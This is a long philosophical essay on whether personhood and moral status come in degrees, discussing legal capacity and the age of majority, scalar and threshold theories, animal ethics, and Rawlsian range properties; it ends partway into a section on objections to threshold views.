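# Degrees of personhood and the legal age of majority

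## What a person is and what it means to come in degrees

In most countries the law treats people as adults from the age of 18, the age of majority. On the day before her eighteenth birthday, a student in Montréal cannot sue anyone herself. A tutor, usually a parent, has to do it for her, according to Éducaloi, a Québec organisation that explains the law to the public. On the day after her birthday, she can sue, rent a flat and manage a large sum of money on her own authority. Éducaloi lists the last two among the powers a minor can gain early through emancipation, a legal step that frees a young person from some or all of her parents' control. The student's memory, judgement and understanding of what a lease commits her to are the same on both days.

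Philosophers usually explain personhood in terms of capacities such as self-awareness, reasoning and self-government, which people acquire slowly and have to different degrees. Yet morality and law mostly treat being a person, like being an adult, as all or nothing. Whether that is a mistake depends partly on what "person" means, and the word has at least three senses.

### Three senses of the word

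In the descriptive sense, a person is a being with certain mental capacities, and describing something as a person does not by itself imply anything about how anyone should treat it. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, says the old puzzle of whether a boy of ten and a man of seventy are the same person concerns this sense. Philosophers disagree about which capacities count. *Personhood* (1998), a chapter in *A Companion to Bioethics*, considers the view that consciousness is enough, and rival views that a person must also have self-consciousness, the capacity for thought or moral agency.

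In the moral sense, a person is a being with the strongest moral claims. Behind this lies the broader idea of moral status, which means mattering morally for one's own sake, so that others owe one something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* offers a homely contrast: nobody needs a reason to throw away a fingernail, but anyone who destroys a being with even very low moral status needs a justification. At the top of the range is full moral status, and writers often call the beings who have it "moral persons". Its core is a very strong presumption against killing such a being, experimenting on it or making it suffer, even for the sake of saving several others. Some philosophers add strong reasons to help it and to treat it fairly. (Kurki warns that "moral person" can also mean a moral agent, someone able to weigh moral reasons and act on them. The two uses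 come apart over infants, who have claims on others but cannot yet deliberate about anything.)

The descriptive and moral senses are hard to keep apart in practice. Leuenberger, in *Who Gets to Be a Person?*, calls personhood a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. A philosopher may define "person" in a way that leaves out people with dementia and then add that their moral status is unaffected. Leuenberger thinks this reassurance comes too late, because denying that they are persons has already made them seem to matter less. That is a good reason to use the word carefully, but not to give up the distinction, since without it a definition would settle whether self-aware beings have stronger claims than others.

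In the legal sense, a person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or bear duties. According to Kurki, Western legal systems recognise two main kinds of legal person, human beings from birth onwards and artificial persons such as limited companies and states. A company can own a building and go to court over it, though hardly anyone thinks that people owe a company anything for its own sake. Conversely, enslaved people were persons in the moral sense, but the law withheld from them most of what legal persons have.

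### Holding rights and exercising them

The student in Montréal was a legal person long before she turned 18. Article 1 of the *Civil Code of Québec* (1991), in the Québec Official Publisher's text, gives "every human being" juridical personality and the full enjoyment of civil rights, with no mention of age. Article 3 adds rights to life, bodily integrity, reputation and privacy. A minor lacks full legal capacity, the power to exercise one's rights oneself, for instance by making a binding contract. Turning 18 changes that capacity but not the person's status as a legal person. Article 158, which OACIQ's *Minors* quotes for Québec's real-estate brokers, provides that a tutor represents the minor in the exercise of civil rights, except where the minor may act alone. The Code's layout follows the same division, with majority listed under the title on the capacity of persons in the French table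 of contents at LégisQuébec (1991).

Kurki illustrates the difference with an infant, Mari, and an adult, Solveig. Mari can own property, and a representative can enter a contract in her name or sue in her name if someone injures her. The rights are Mari's, and the representative has to use them for her benefit. Solveig can do all this for herself, and she also answers in court for what she does. An animal in the same legal system cannot be a party to a contract, even through a human representative. Mari therefore differs from the animal in legal personhood, and from Solveig in capacity and responsibility.

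Kurki would describe the same facts in different terms, because "legal capacity" has more than one meaning. In civil-law countries it traditionally means the ability to hold rights, which infants have, while in disability law it often means the power to make one's own decisions. Kurki instead speaks of "passive" and "active" legal personhood, and in these terms Mari has only the passive part.

A child is a legal person with limited legal capacity, and the limits loosen before they end at the age of majority. In Québec, for example, a 14-year-old may consent alone to the medical care that her health requires.

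### Three claims about degrees

The statement that personhood is a matter of degree can mean any of the following:

1. The capacities behind personhood come in degrees. This is a claim about minds, and it is hard to dispute.
2. Moral status comes in degrees. This is a moral claim: some beings matter more than others for their own sake.
3. Legal treatment should come in degrees. This is a claim about which rules a society ought to have.

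People often slide from one claim to the next, but accepting one doesn't require accepting the one after it. For example, most people believe, roughly, that human beings reason and plan unequally well but are still moral equals, so a poor planner has just as strong a right not to be killed as a brilliant one.

Graded moral status does not require graded law. A legislator who thinks that moral status rises gradually through infancy may still want a single law of homicide for newborns and adults, because she does not trust courts to measure infant minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument that, without a simple criterion such as being human, people would set the threshold for full moral status in different places, and their mistakes would harm vulnerable people who have that status. The philosopher Shelly Kagan accepts part of this reasoning. He thinks that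 moral status varies with a being's mental capacities, but, as Floris and Timmer (2025) note in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, he defends a small number of levels on practical grounds.

One can also support graded law while rejecting graded status. On the usual view, a seven-year-old has full moral status, but adults may overrule her for her own good. Legislators can give children powers in stages without thinking that a seven-year-old matters less than a fourteen-year-old. Nor does anyone have to believe that the student in Montréal came to matter more on her birthday.

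Degrees of moral status can be understood by the strength of the reasons that protect a being. There might be a very stringent reason not to kill an adult human, a strong but less stringent one not to kill a dog, and a weak one not to kill a fish. Degrees can also be understood by which protections apply at all. Perhaps there is a presumption against causing a chicken pain but none against killing it. Timmer treats the weight of the reasons and the range of rights and interests that count as separate dimensions, so a being could stand higher on one without standing higher on the other.

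A stronger reason to save one being than another is not by itself evidence that the first has higher status. If a human would lose much more by dying than a rabbit would, there is more reason to save the human even if the two have the same status.

### Scalar, binary and threshold properties

A scalar property, such as height, comes in degrees, while a binary property, such as having passed a test, is either present or absent. Floris and Timmer point out that a theory of moral status can be "scalar" in two ways. The status itself may vary in degree, or only the property that gives rise to it may vary. Much confusion about degrees of personhood comes from mistaking one for the other.

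Binary properties often depend on scalar ones. Passing a test is binary, but it consists in getting a high enough score, which is scalar. Similarly, whether water has frozen is binary but depends on its temperature, which is scalar. The point on the scale at which a different status or treatment begins is a threshold, and the binary property of having reached it can be called a threshold property. The political philosopher John Rawls used the related term "range property" for the binary property of falling anywhere within a given range of a scalar one.

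Being of full age is a threshold property in this sense. Age is scalar, but a student one day short of 18 lacks full age altogether, and a woman of eighty has it no more than a man of nineteen does. The choice of scale is peculiar, because the law measures years although it is mostly concerned with competence, the ability to make a given kind of decision well enough to be entitled to make it oneself. Age serves as a proxy because anyone can check it.

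Thresholds also differ in what determines them. Water's chemistry determines its freezing point, while examiners choose a pass mark. Floris and Timmer argue that a threshold for moral status cannot be explained in either way, which leaves any particular line open to the charge of being arbitrary.

Some binary properties may not rest on a scale. Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, argues that defenders of moral equality must base it on such a property. He tentatively suggests the capacity for phenomenal consciousness, which a creature has if there can be something it is like to be that creature. On his proposal, all creatures with this capacity would count equally, however faint or rich their experience.

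### When capacities do not line up

Calling one being "more of a person" than another suggests that all beings fall on a single scale. Leuenberger reports the philosopher David DeGrazia's objection that the capacities behind personhood have several dimensions as well as degrees. Self-awareness alone can be bodily, social or introspective, and a creature might be strong in one and weak in another.

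Invented scores show what follows. Suppose that three beings have been given marks out of ten for three capacities.

| Being | Memory | Planning | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 9 | 7 | 2 |

A cautious rule is to rank one being above another only if it scores at least as high on every capacity and higher on at least one. A ranks above B by that rule. But A and C cannot be ranked, because C remembers and plans better while A is much better at language. B and C cannot be ranked either, for the same reason.

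A and C are unranked relative to each other, not tied, because A ranks above B and C does not. The rule produces a partial order, in which some pairs are ranked and others are not.

One way to force a complete ranking is to add up the marks, but the ranking then depends on how the capacities are weighted. If the three capacities count equally, the totals are 21 for A, 18 for C and 15 for B. If language counts for only a fifth as much as each of the others, C comes first with 16.4, ahead of A with 14.6 and B with 10.2. If language counts triple, C comes last with 22, behind A with 37 and B with 27. A ranks above B under all three weightings, while C can rank first, second or last. Better measurement of memory or language would not settle the ranking, because the dispute is over how much each matters to being a person.

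A threshold does not remove the difficulty, because someone must first decide how the capacities combine into a single scale. If a person needs at least 4 in every capacity, A and B are persons and C is not. If a person needs a total of at least 16, with equal weights, A and C are persons and B is not.

### Scalar, nonscalar and hybrid theories

Floris and Timmer sort theories of moral status by whether the status itself varies. On a scalar theory, a being with more of the relevant property has more status. Their example is Kagan's theory, in which all animals that can have experiences that feel good or bad (sentient animals) count, but an elephant's interests count for more than a lizard's comparable interests.

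Nonscalar theories give equal status to every being that has enough of the property. Tom Regan, who defended animal rights, held that all and only "subjects-of-a-life" have moral status. Such a being has, among other things, memory, a sense of the future and a welfare of its own, and further differences in capacity do not affect its status. A nonscalar theory may have more than one tier, as long as the beings within each tier have equal status.

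A hybrid theory combines the two. In the version Floris and Timmer describe, all beings above a threshold of personhood have equal status, and the status of beings below it varies with their sentience.

If a mouse, a dolphin, a three-year-old child and an adult have increasing levels of capacity, a simple scalar theory gives them four increasing levels of moral status, so the adult ranks above the child. If the threshold lies between the dolphin and the child, the hybrid theory makes the child and the adult equals, with the dolphin below them and the mouse below the dolphin. A nonscalar theory with only this threshold also makes the child and the adult equals, but gives the dolphin and the mouse no moral status. Regan avoids this result by setting his threshold much lower, so that it includes many animals.

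## The case for degrees of personhood and of moral status

The usual argument that personhood comes in degrees has three premises:

1. Being a person consists in having certain capacities, such as self-awareness, reasoning and self-government.
2. Beings have those capacities to different degrees.
3. Nothing else fixes a sharp boundary between persons and everything else.

If all three are true, personhood itself seems to come in degrees. The argument uses "person" in its descriptive sense, so nothing follows yet about how much any being matters.

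The conclusion can sound wrong even if it is right. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, explains why with the word "relative". In one sense of the word, parents and remote cousins are equally relatives, since everyone either is a relative or isn't. But some relatives are closer than others. Parfit would say that being a relative has no degrees in its logic (how the word works) but has degrees in its nature (what the relationship consists in). Personhood may be similar. If so, "all persons are equally persons" would be true only in the trivial way that "all relatives are equally relatives" is true.

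### Do capacities make someone a person?

A newborn can feel hunger and pain, but she cannot reason or think of herself as someone with a future. If being a person requires those last two abilities, she is not one yet. According to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Persons*, the philosopher Michael Tooley argued in 1983 that late-term fetuses and even newborns are not persons in the moral sense. Many people would sooner deny that personhood requires such abilities than agree with him. His conclusion is easier to accept in the descriptive sense, as a claim about what newborns cannot yet do.

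The same problem arises with advanced dementia at the other end of life, and with great apes outside our species. Santa Clara University's *Some Issues in Contemporary Neurological Science and Technology* discusses the philosopher Mary Anne Warren, who seems to treat reasoning as both necessary and sufficient for personhood. On that criterion chimpanzees and dolphins might be persons, while some people with dementia would not be. It is hard to find a set of capacities that every human being has and no other being has.

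In *The Failure of Theories of Personhood*, Beauchamp (1999) argues that no set of cognitive properties confers moral standing, and that being a person in the descriptive sense, which he calls metaphysical personhood, does not make a being a person in the moral sense. Someone who agrees with him can still accept that self-awareness comes in degrees. His view therefore does little to weaken the argument about descriptive personhood, but it is a serious objection to extending that argument to moral status.

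### Do those capacities come in degrees?

The second premise is hard to deny for most of the usual candidates. A two-year-old can want a toy and work out how to reach it, but it will be years before she can ask whether she ought to want it. A man with advancing dementia may lose track of the year and still know that he doesn't want a stranger to wash him. A great ape may be aware of its body and of its place in a group without being able to reflect on its own thoughts.

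The premise is less secure if personhood depends on consciousness alone. Tooley's *Personhood* treats "Is personhood a matter of degree?" as a basic question of its own, separate from the question of which properties make something a person. The two are connected, though, as the positions he examines show. Suppose that consciousness is sufficient for personhood, and that a creature either has some experience or has none. Then the newborn, the man with dementia and the ape are all persons, and the argument for degrees fails at its second premise. If moral agency is necessary, degrees are easy to find, because children learn to recognise and act on moral reasons over many years. (Tooley's 1983 claim about newborns doesn't settle the matter. It is a claim about who is not yet a person, and personhood could still arrive either gradually or all at once.)

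### Could something else fix the boundary?

Birth changes a baby's surroundings far more than it changes her mind. Belonging to the human species would give a sharper line, but it isn't a capacity, so anyone who relies on it gives up the first premise.

A bolder reply is that personhood is a further fact beyond a being's capacities, and that it must hold completely or not at all. Parfit calls this the Simple View and contrasts it with the Complex View, on which personhood just consists in more specific facts that come in degrees. The two views differ on the question "When precisely does an embryo become a person?" A defender of the Simple View has to believe that this question has an exact answer, even if nobody can discover it. On the Complex View, someone who knew everything about the embryo's capacities at each stage would have nothing left to find out about whether it was a person.

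Personhood might also appear abruptly, only when several capacities fit together in the right way. Floris and Timmer consider such "click views" of moral status in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*. They allow that such a view might be plausible for a minimal property such as consciousness, but they think it is much less promising for autonomy or rational agency, and they know of no theory that develops it.

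Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Without a sharp boundary, there could still be clear persons, clear non-persons and some cases in between that have no answer. DeGrazia argued in 1997 that anyone who wanted to settle whether great apes are persons would have to choose arbitrary cut-off points. Leuenberger prefers to leave the marginal cases undecided, and concludes that philosophers should stop trying to draw the line. She suggests instead describing which capacities a being has, such as agency, self-awareness and the ability to tell a story about its own life, and treating it accordingly.

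The claim that personhood has degrees differs slightly from the claim that, in the cases in between, there is no answer to whether someone is a person. If personhood has degrees, a child is more of a person at four than she was at two. Nobody can say that about her on the second view, although she does reason better at four.

### From one person to none, one cell at a time

In 2020 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel turned the problem into a gradual series of cases. The series begins with an ordinary human being whose personhood no one would reasonably doubt and ends with something that clearly isn't a person, with as many tiny steps in between as one likes. Real examples of the far end are contentious, because some philosophers count a fertilised egg or an irreversibly comatose patient as a person. Schwitzgebel therefore turns to science fiction and imagines removing cells from someone's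 body one at a time, while keeping the body alive, until a single neuron remains.

He also describes a series of cases between one person and two. One brain might slowly bud off another, or someone might connect two people's brains, link by link, until they work as one person with one stream of experience.

One can describe such a series in three ways, and each has a drawback. The first is to say that there is a sudden jump, so that at some point removing one more cell ends a person, though removing the cell before it did not. Personhood then stays all or nothing, and people still come in whole numbers. But it is very hard to believe that one cell could matter so much, and Schwitzgebel finds it implausible. A growing child who became a person by such a jump might also have done so while asleep.

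Another possibility is to accept that personhood comes in degrees. A being would be a kind-of person partway through the removal of its cells, and perhaps a person and a half partway through the budding of its brain. Floris and Timmer report that McMahan similarly gives an intermediate moral status to beings whom it would be arbitrary either to include or to exclude. Schwitzgebel worries that if we accept gradations hastily, people with disabilities might be the first human beings whom others describe as less than full persons. Gradations also make it harder to count persons, because two beings who are each half a person don't add up to one person the way two half-pints add up to a pint.

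Finally, one can say that the concept of a person breaks down. Some concepts rest on a false assumption, like that of the luminiferous ether, which physicists once thought carried light. Others apply only within a limited range, as "prime" applies only to numbers. "Person" may apply only where each body has one mind. The drawback of this view is that the concept then gives no guidance in exactly the cases where people are unsure what to do. Schwitzgebel imagines a future in which intelligent AI or biological systems can divide and merge at will. People might then have to abandon the concept, he suggests.

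The series is a strong argument against the jump, but a weaker one for preferring gradations to breakdown, because both fit the same facts about cells and capacities. Gradations seem the more useful description of a child, a patient with dementia or an ape, since one can say in which respects each resembles an ordinary adult and roughly how closely. But calling two brains halfway to merging "a person and a half" adds nothing to a description of how they are connected.

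### Perring on patients

The philosopher Christian Perring brought the argument into medicine in 1997. He begins with a naturalist conception of persons, using Parfit's view as his example. On that view, being a person consists in more specific facts, such as being rational. Those facts hold to different degrees, so it makes sense to say that one individual has a greater degree of personhood than another.

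Perring distinguishes criteria of general personhood, which separate persons from non-persons, from criteria of particular personhood, which separate one person from another. Dementia can affect both. A patient may reason much less well than she used to, which bears on general personhood. She may also have few remaining links of memory, intention and character with the woman she was ten years ago, which bears on particular personhood.

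Parfit calls the holding of such links "connectedness", and one of his examples suggests why it might matter in a hospital. A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia expects to inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. At his request, she promises never to consent, even if he later begs her to. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to consent. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the older one cannot cancel it. The family of a patient with dementia can face a similar conflict if she once asked them to refuse life-prolonging treatment and now seems content.

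Perring argues that degrees of personhood have consequences for the rights to life, self-determination and treatment. In his view, doctors may sometimes have to judge the value of a patient's life to decide what treatment, if any, to give, and the patient's degree of personhood is one relevant factor. He admits that such judgements may be emotionally difficult and politically dangerous.

Of the three rights, self-determination has the strongest case for grading, because a patient who cannot understand a choice cannot make it. But a person can lose that right without mattering less. In *On the Idea of Degrees of Moral Status*, Timmer (2023) imagines that only adults have a right to self-determination and only children have a right to unstructured time for play. The rights would differ, but the reasons to protect them could be equally weighty.

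A right to treatment depends heavily on what the treatment would do. Morphine can help a patient with severe dementia as much as it helps anyone else in the same pain, and her lower degree of personhood is no obvious reason to withhold it.

Perring's view is most controversial when applied to the right to life. A patient may have less to gain from another year than she once had, which is a familiar reason against aggressive treatment. It is a stronger claim that her life also merits less protection because she is less of a person, and that claim requires a premise about moral status.

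### From personhood to moral status

One premise for this case comes from Parfit, who says that when some morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, it is more plausible to claim that it has less importance, and in extreme cases none. Most people reason this way about relatives. They believe they have stronger duties to a sister than to a third cousin, and perhaps no special duty to a more distant relative.

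Applied to personhood, the premise bears on the moral status of embryos and of other animals. If embryos become people only by degrees, the principle forbidding murder may not fully apply to them. And if the difference between people and other animals is less deep than it seemed, it is easier to deny that human welfare takes absolute precedence over animal welfare. Parfit claims only that the premise makes such views more plausible, and he does not defend the premise itself.

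The view that personhood and moral status come in degrees needs defending, because not every important status does. Someone who narrowly passes a driving test may drive on the same roads as someone with a perfect score. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026), which proposes protections for AI systems that might be conscious, notes a more general challenge from Wendler, who argued in 2023 that no property enhances moral status. The paper responds by grading specific protective obligations and leaving aside abstract moral importance. That may be a sensible way to make policy, but it doesn't show that Wendler is wrong.

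### DeGrazia's two models

Many people seem to believe in degrees of moral status. DeGrazia's *Moral Status As a Matter of Degree?* (2008) starts from the common opinions that fetuses and sentient animals have moral status, but less than ordinary persons do. DeGrazia then presents two models of what "less" could mean, which Allegri's *Unitarianism or Hierarchical Approach for Moral Status?* (2021) explains in detail.

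In the unequal consideration model, the same interest counts for more in one being than in another. A human and a lizard may have the same interest in avoiding a certain pain, but under this model it is worse to hurt the human. In the model's two-tier form, persons have full status and all other sentient beings have a lower one. In its sliding-scale form, great apes and dolphins rank a little below humans, elephants and monkeys somewhat lower, and rodents much lower.

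In the unequal interests model, the same interest counts equally whoever has it, but some beings have more at stake. A person usually loses more by dying than a mouse does, so killing the person is worse. DeGrazia thinks such differences can be large enough to justify saying that persons have higher moral status.

The first model leaves open how much less the lower being's interests count. Timmer distinguishes three possibilities. The reason to protect the higher being might always outweigh the reason to protect the lower one. It might usually do so, in which case a minor harm to a human could still be justified if it prevented a major harm to a mouse. Or it might disable the competing reason, so that nobody weighs the two against each other.

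### A human and a dog

Some invented numbers can illustrate the difference between the models. Suppose the moral importance of an interest is the amount a being stands to gain or lose, multiplied by a weight for that being's status. The human's weight is 1 under both models. The dog's weight is 1 under equal consideration and 0.5 under unequal consideration.

In the first case, the human and the dog each face 10 units of pain, equal in intensity and duration. In the second, each faces death. The human would lose 40 years at 10 units of well-being a year, and the dog would lose 8 years at 5 units a year.

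| Case | Human | Dog, equal consideration | Dog, unequal consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pain | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Death | 400 | 40 | 20 |

Saving the human's life takes priority under both models, so the common conviction that one should do so is not evidence for either. The pain case is a better test. Under equal consideration it is a tie, while under unequal consideration the human comes first. If the dog's pain rises to 15 units, the dog comes first under equal consideration. Under unequal consideration the human still comes first, by 10 to 7.5, until the dog's pain reaches 20 units.

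Age can also reverse the stakes. A human with one year left would lose 10 units by dying, while the dog would still lose 40. Equal consideration then favours saving the dog, and so does weighting the dog's interests at 0.5, which reduces its loss to 20. Anyone who would save the human must weight the dog's interests at less than a quarter of the human's, or have some other reason.

This last case poses a problem for the claim that having more at stake means having a higher moral status. A woman with 40 years left to live has more to lose than an older woman with one year left, but hardly anyone would say that she has a higher moral status. It seems clearer to say that she has a greater interest in surviving.

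### Singer and the equal consideration of interests

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer accepts that a human may have more to lose than a dog, but sees no need to add a difference in moral status. Under his principle of equal consideration, the interests of any conscious being count as much as the similar interests of any other. In a passage that Allegri quotes, Singer concludes that animals capable of pain or pleasure have "a fundamentally equal moral status".

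The principle can justify very unequal treatment. A child has an interest in learning arithmetic and a rat has none, so sending only the child to school is not unjust to the rat. But if a burn is equally painful for both, the child's greater intelligence is no reason to give her pain more weight. If she also dreads the next burn or has nightmares about this one, she suffers more in total, and that additional suffering is what counts for more.

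Singer's view also faces a difficulty. It seems to imply that if a young rat has a slightly worse toothache than a human child, and there is only enough painkiller for one of them, the rat should have it. Most people would give it to the child without hesitating. Singer regards common sense as a poor guide to such conflicts, and there is some reason to suspect bias here, since the people who rank humans above rats are all human.

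### DeGrazia's considerations for and against

DeGrazia agrees with Singer about equal consideration but for a long time disagreed with him about equal status. In *Response* (1991), he argues that equal consideration does not entail equal status. He says that without differences in status, there would be no more reason to save a human person than a trout when a lifeboat cannot hold both. But this is a weak argument against Singer, who can say that the person stands to lose far more than the trout. In 2008, DeGrazia makes a more careful case for degrees, arguing that some human and animal interests are so far from comparable that it is no distortion to call the human's status higher.

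Opponents of degrees of moral status, including the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, argue that their view is simpler. If killing a person is worse than killing a mouse because it does more harm, degrees of status aren't needed to explain the difference. DeGrazia acknowledges that both sides might agree about all of people's obligations to animals. Allegri goes further and calls this part of the dispute verbal.

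By contrast, DeGrazia's argument against unequal consideration has practical consequences. Morality requires people to treat relevantly similar cases similarly, so anyone who gives less weight to a dog's pain than to an equal human pain has to identify a relevant difference between them. DeGrazia thinks an interest in avoiding pain is relevantly similar no matter who has it.

DeGrazia's later terminology is closer to Singer's. In *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, Douglas describes an "Interests Model" that DeGrazia tentatively defends, in which all sentient beings have the same moral status although some are owed more. DeGrazia and Joseph Millum again count the comparable interests of all sentient beings equally in *Moral Status*, a chapter of their 2021 book *A Theory of Bioethics*.

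Allegri's own compromise is to count equal pains equally but to value lives by degree of personhood, so that a life's value rises with mental complexity. He thinks that early death harms every sentient being by depriving it of future satisfactions, and that it harms a person further by frustrating the desire to go on living and all the plans that depend on doing so.

### Kagan's hierarchy

Kagan rejects equal consideration outright. His book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019) defends hierarchy, his term for the view that animals count morally but less than people do, and that some animals count less than others. The opposing view, which he calls unitarianism, is that everyone who counts has the same status.

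In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan bases the view on two ideas. The first is that the features that give a being moral standing come in degrees. The second is that we would expect beings with more of those features to count for more, unless something special prevents it. This second idea is close to Parfit's premise about relatives, but it is only a presumption, and much of the later argument depends on what might override it.

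Kagan also appeals to a case in which a person and a mouse have equally intense and equally long toothaches, and there is enough painkiller for only one. According to Allegri, Kagan is strongly inclined to help the person because she is a more valuable sort of being. But Kagan admits that the example may not isolate status. The mouse may forget its toothache at once, while the person will remember hers, so she may suffer the greater loss.

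He believes that most people share his view that animals count for less. The philosopher Willem van der Deijl, in a review essay on the book, says that people commonly hold, usually implicitly, that the badness of pain does not depend on who feels it. Perhaps many people hold both opinions and seldom have to choose. Either way, appealing to common sense can't settle much when philosophers disagree about what it is.

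The philosopher Nicolas Delon objects that hierarchy counts the same thing twice. In the invented example above, the dog's more limited capacity for well-being has already reduced what it loses by dying from 10 units a year to 5. If that same capacity is also the reason for multiplying the result by 0.5, the calculation discounts the dog's loss twice for the same reason. A defender of hierarchy can avoid this objection by basing status on something else, such as autonomy, but must then explain why autonomy should affect how much a toothache matters.

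Kagan's view is compatible with condemning how people treat animals now. He calls that treatment a moral horror and thinks that animals count for far more than people ordinarily recognise.

### What hierarchy does to human equality

If status rises with psychological capacity, a difficulty follows that Kagan calls the problem of normal variation. Ordinary adults differ in how well they reason, plan and govern themselves, so some of them should have a slightly higher moral status than others. (Hierarchy also allows for beings with a higher status than ours, and it threatens to give a lower one to humans with severe cognitive disabilities.)

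Kagan's first answer is that the differences are trivial. The difference in status between two ordinary adults is so small, compared with that between a fly and a person, that people may ignore it in practice. He finds this answer mostly satisfactory but knows that many readers won't. Small differences can also have large effects when everything else is equal. If two patients have the same illness and prospects, and there is only one dose of medicine, a tiny difference in status would be enough to decide who gets it.

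His second answer relies on what he calls practical realism. Moral rules have to suit the people who will follow them, and those people have limited knowledge and limited motivation. A rule with dozens of levels of status would lead to constant mistakes, because nobody could reliably tell which individuals belonged at which level. Kagan expects the best rules to have about half a dozen levels at most. He offers the following only as an illustration:

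| Level | Possible members |
|---|---|
| Highest | Persons |
| Second | Dolphins, whales, squid, great apes |
| Third | Dogs, pigs, parrots |
| Fourth | Rabbits, cows, squirrels |
| Fifth | Other birds, fish, reptiles |
| Lowest | Insects, spiders |

People would ordinarily assign a level by species or broader biological group, without examining each animal. They would make exceptions in obvious cases. If a vitamin turned a golden retriever into a creature that wrote poetry and discussed its plans for next summer, the dog would have the same status as a human person.

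On this scheme, a great ape stands just below persons. A child would presumably have the highest status from the start because she is human, even though her capacities are still developing. Most people with dementia would probably keep that status too, since Kagan thinks people are bad at identifying humans who fall just short of being persons. He leaves open whether the most severely impaired humans should have a lower status. So although his theory starts from graded capacities, in everyday life it would work much like the all-or-nothing view of persons that most people already hold.

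Having levels also brings back thresholds. Floris and Timmer point out that Kagan must explain why each level begins where it does, which a smooth scale would not require. Kagan can reply that practical rules need only be workable. But the number of levels then depends on facts about human abilities that nobody has established. If people are worse at telling minds apart than he supposes, the best rules might have a single level for every creature that counts, and practical grounds would favor unitarianism. If people are better at it, there might be more levels, though he doubts that even two or three times as many would put ordinary adults on different levels.

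On this account, the case for treating all adults as equals rests largely on the difficulty of measuring their capacities for reasoning and self-government. A reliable test would remove part of that case, although people might still be unable to bring themselves to act on the results. Those who think a poor planner and a brilliant one are equals regardless of any test result need another basis for equality, such as a range property that both fully possess.

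## A threshold with equality above it

A poor planner and a brilliant one can be complete equals if their equality rests on a property that doesn't come in degrees. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), Rawls proposes such a property. He says the beings entitled to equal justice are "moral persons", who can have both a conception of their own good, expressed in a rational plan of life, and a sense of justice. A sense of justice is a normally effective desire to apply principles of justice and act on them.

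People have both capacities to different degrees, but Rawls thinks this makes no difference to their basic rights, because all that counts is reaching a certain minimum. Having reached it is a range property, which he explains with a circle. A point (x, y) is inside the circle of radius 1 around (0, 0) if x² + y² is less than 1. The point (0.9, 0.4), for which the sum is 0.97, is close to the edge but no less inside than the centre.

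On this view, great skill in judging questions of justice is a natural asset like any other. Someone who has it may become a judge and enjoy the benefits that properly go with the office. Rawls's difference principle, which, roughly, allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, governs those benefits. But the judge has no greater freedom of speech or conscience than the people who appear before her.

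The minimum is low, and Rawls says that no race or recognised group of human beings fails to reach it. An undeveloped capacity also qualifies, so infants have the full protection of justice, although parents or guardians normally exercise their rights for them. He says only that people who permanently lack the capacity "may present a difficulty". He claims that the capacity is sufficient for equal justice, but leaves open whether it is necessary. He thinks people owe animals compassion and humanity, but not strict justice.

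Rawls also considers the simpler idea that equality is just a presumption in favour of treating people alike unless there is a reason not to. He objects that a slave or caste system could satisfy it, since the presumption puts no limit on what counts as a reason. It also does not specify which beings it applies to.

Rawls suspects that people have thought unequal capacities undermine equal rights because they take for granted a theory that aims to maximise something. If justice required the greatest total satisfaction, people who were better at turning resources or liberties into satisfaction might have a claim to more of them. His own theory does not maximise a total. Its principles are the ones people would agree to in an "original position", an imagined situation in which nobody knows their own talents or place in society. Rawls writes that "those who can give justice are owed justice",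 and these principles apply on the same terms to everyone able to take part in such an agreement.

He admits that none of this is strictly an argument. The original position may explain why people have equal rights once they have qualified for them. But if having a sense of justice entitles someone to justice, it is natural to ask why having a better sense of justice doesn't entitle her to more.

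### Reasons to ignore the differences

The political philosopher Ian Carter (2021) argues in *Basic Equality Revisited* that respecting people involves not acting on assessments of their basic capacities as agents, provided that those capacities are above a minimum. He calls this "opacity respect". A passport clerk has to check who the applicants are, but she would insult them if she served them in order of how well they reasoned. Carter accepts that some of them reason better than others, but he thinks there are moral reasons to attend only to the fact that all of them are above the minimum.

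People constantly assess one another, though, and often have to. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, responds to the objection that his account would absurdly forbid many of these assessments. One version of the account requires opacity respect only from the state towards its citizens. Another requires individuals to ignore differences in basic capacities, and the state to ignore certain non-basic ones too. An employer could then presumably still hire the better accountant, because skill at accounting isn't a basic capacity.

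Opacity respect is a plausible account of how officials should treat adults, but it is less clear that it can be the basis of equality. If officials should not inspect adults' capacities because everyone above the minimum is an equal, the account assumes what it is supposed to establish. If they should not do so because inspection is humiliating, the same reason seems to apply to some people below the minimum, since a man with dementia may find it just as humiliating when strangers test his memory.

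The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron uses range properties to defend the broader claim that there are no fundamental moral divisions among humans like the one many people see between humans and other animals. He explores this idea in *Basic equality* (2008) and later gave a series of lectures on the subject. In one lecture, summarised in the University of Edinburgh's *Looking for a range property*, he finds the same approach in Thomas Hobbes, who based equality on people's vulnerability to one another, and Immanuel Kant, who based it on their moral capacities.

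Waldron's book *One Another's Equals* (2017) grew out of the lectures and relies on several range properties, including the capacities for reason, personal autonomy, moral thought and love. Waldron thinks people's attention should move back and forth between the range property and the particular form it takes in each individual, whereas Carter asks them to look away from the differences. Waldron calls this movement "scintillation". For example, a teacher might fail a student's essay and still give her appeal against the mark the same hearing as anyone else's.

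The example of the teacher shows that people can treat someone as an equal while judging her work to be worse. But it doesn't explain why basic rights should depend on the range and not on the differences within it. Waldron's explanation draws on his Christian faith, so it won't persuade readers who don't share it. *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality* (Floris, 2023) offers a secular alternative closer to Carter's. On this account, human beings are owed a moral attitude as holders of moral status, and that attitude explains why the differences don't matter.

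### Two objections to the threshold

In Floris and Timmer's numerical version of the example, the dolphin has the capacity that confers moral status to degree 4, the three-year-old child to degree 6 and the adult to degree 10. We can suppose that the mouse has it to degree 2. The threshold for the status of a person is 5.

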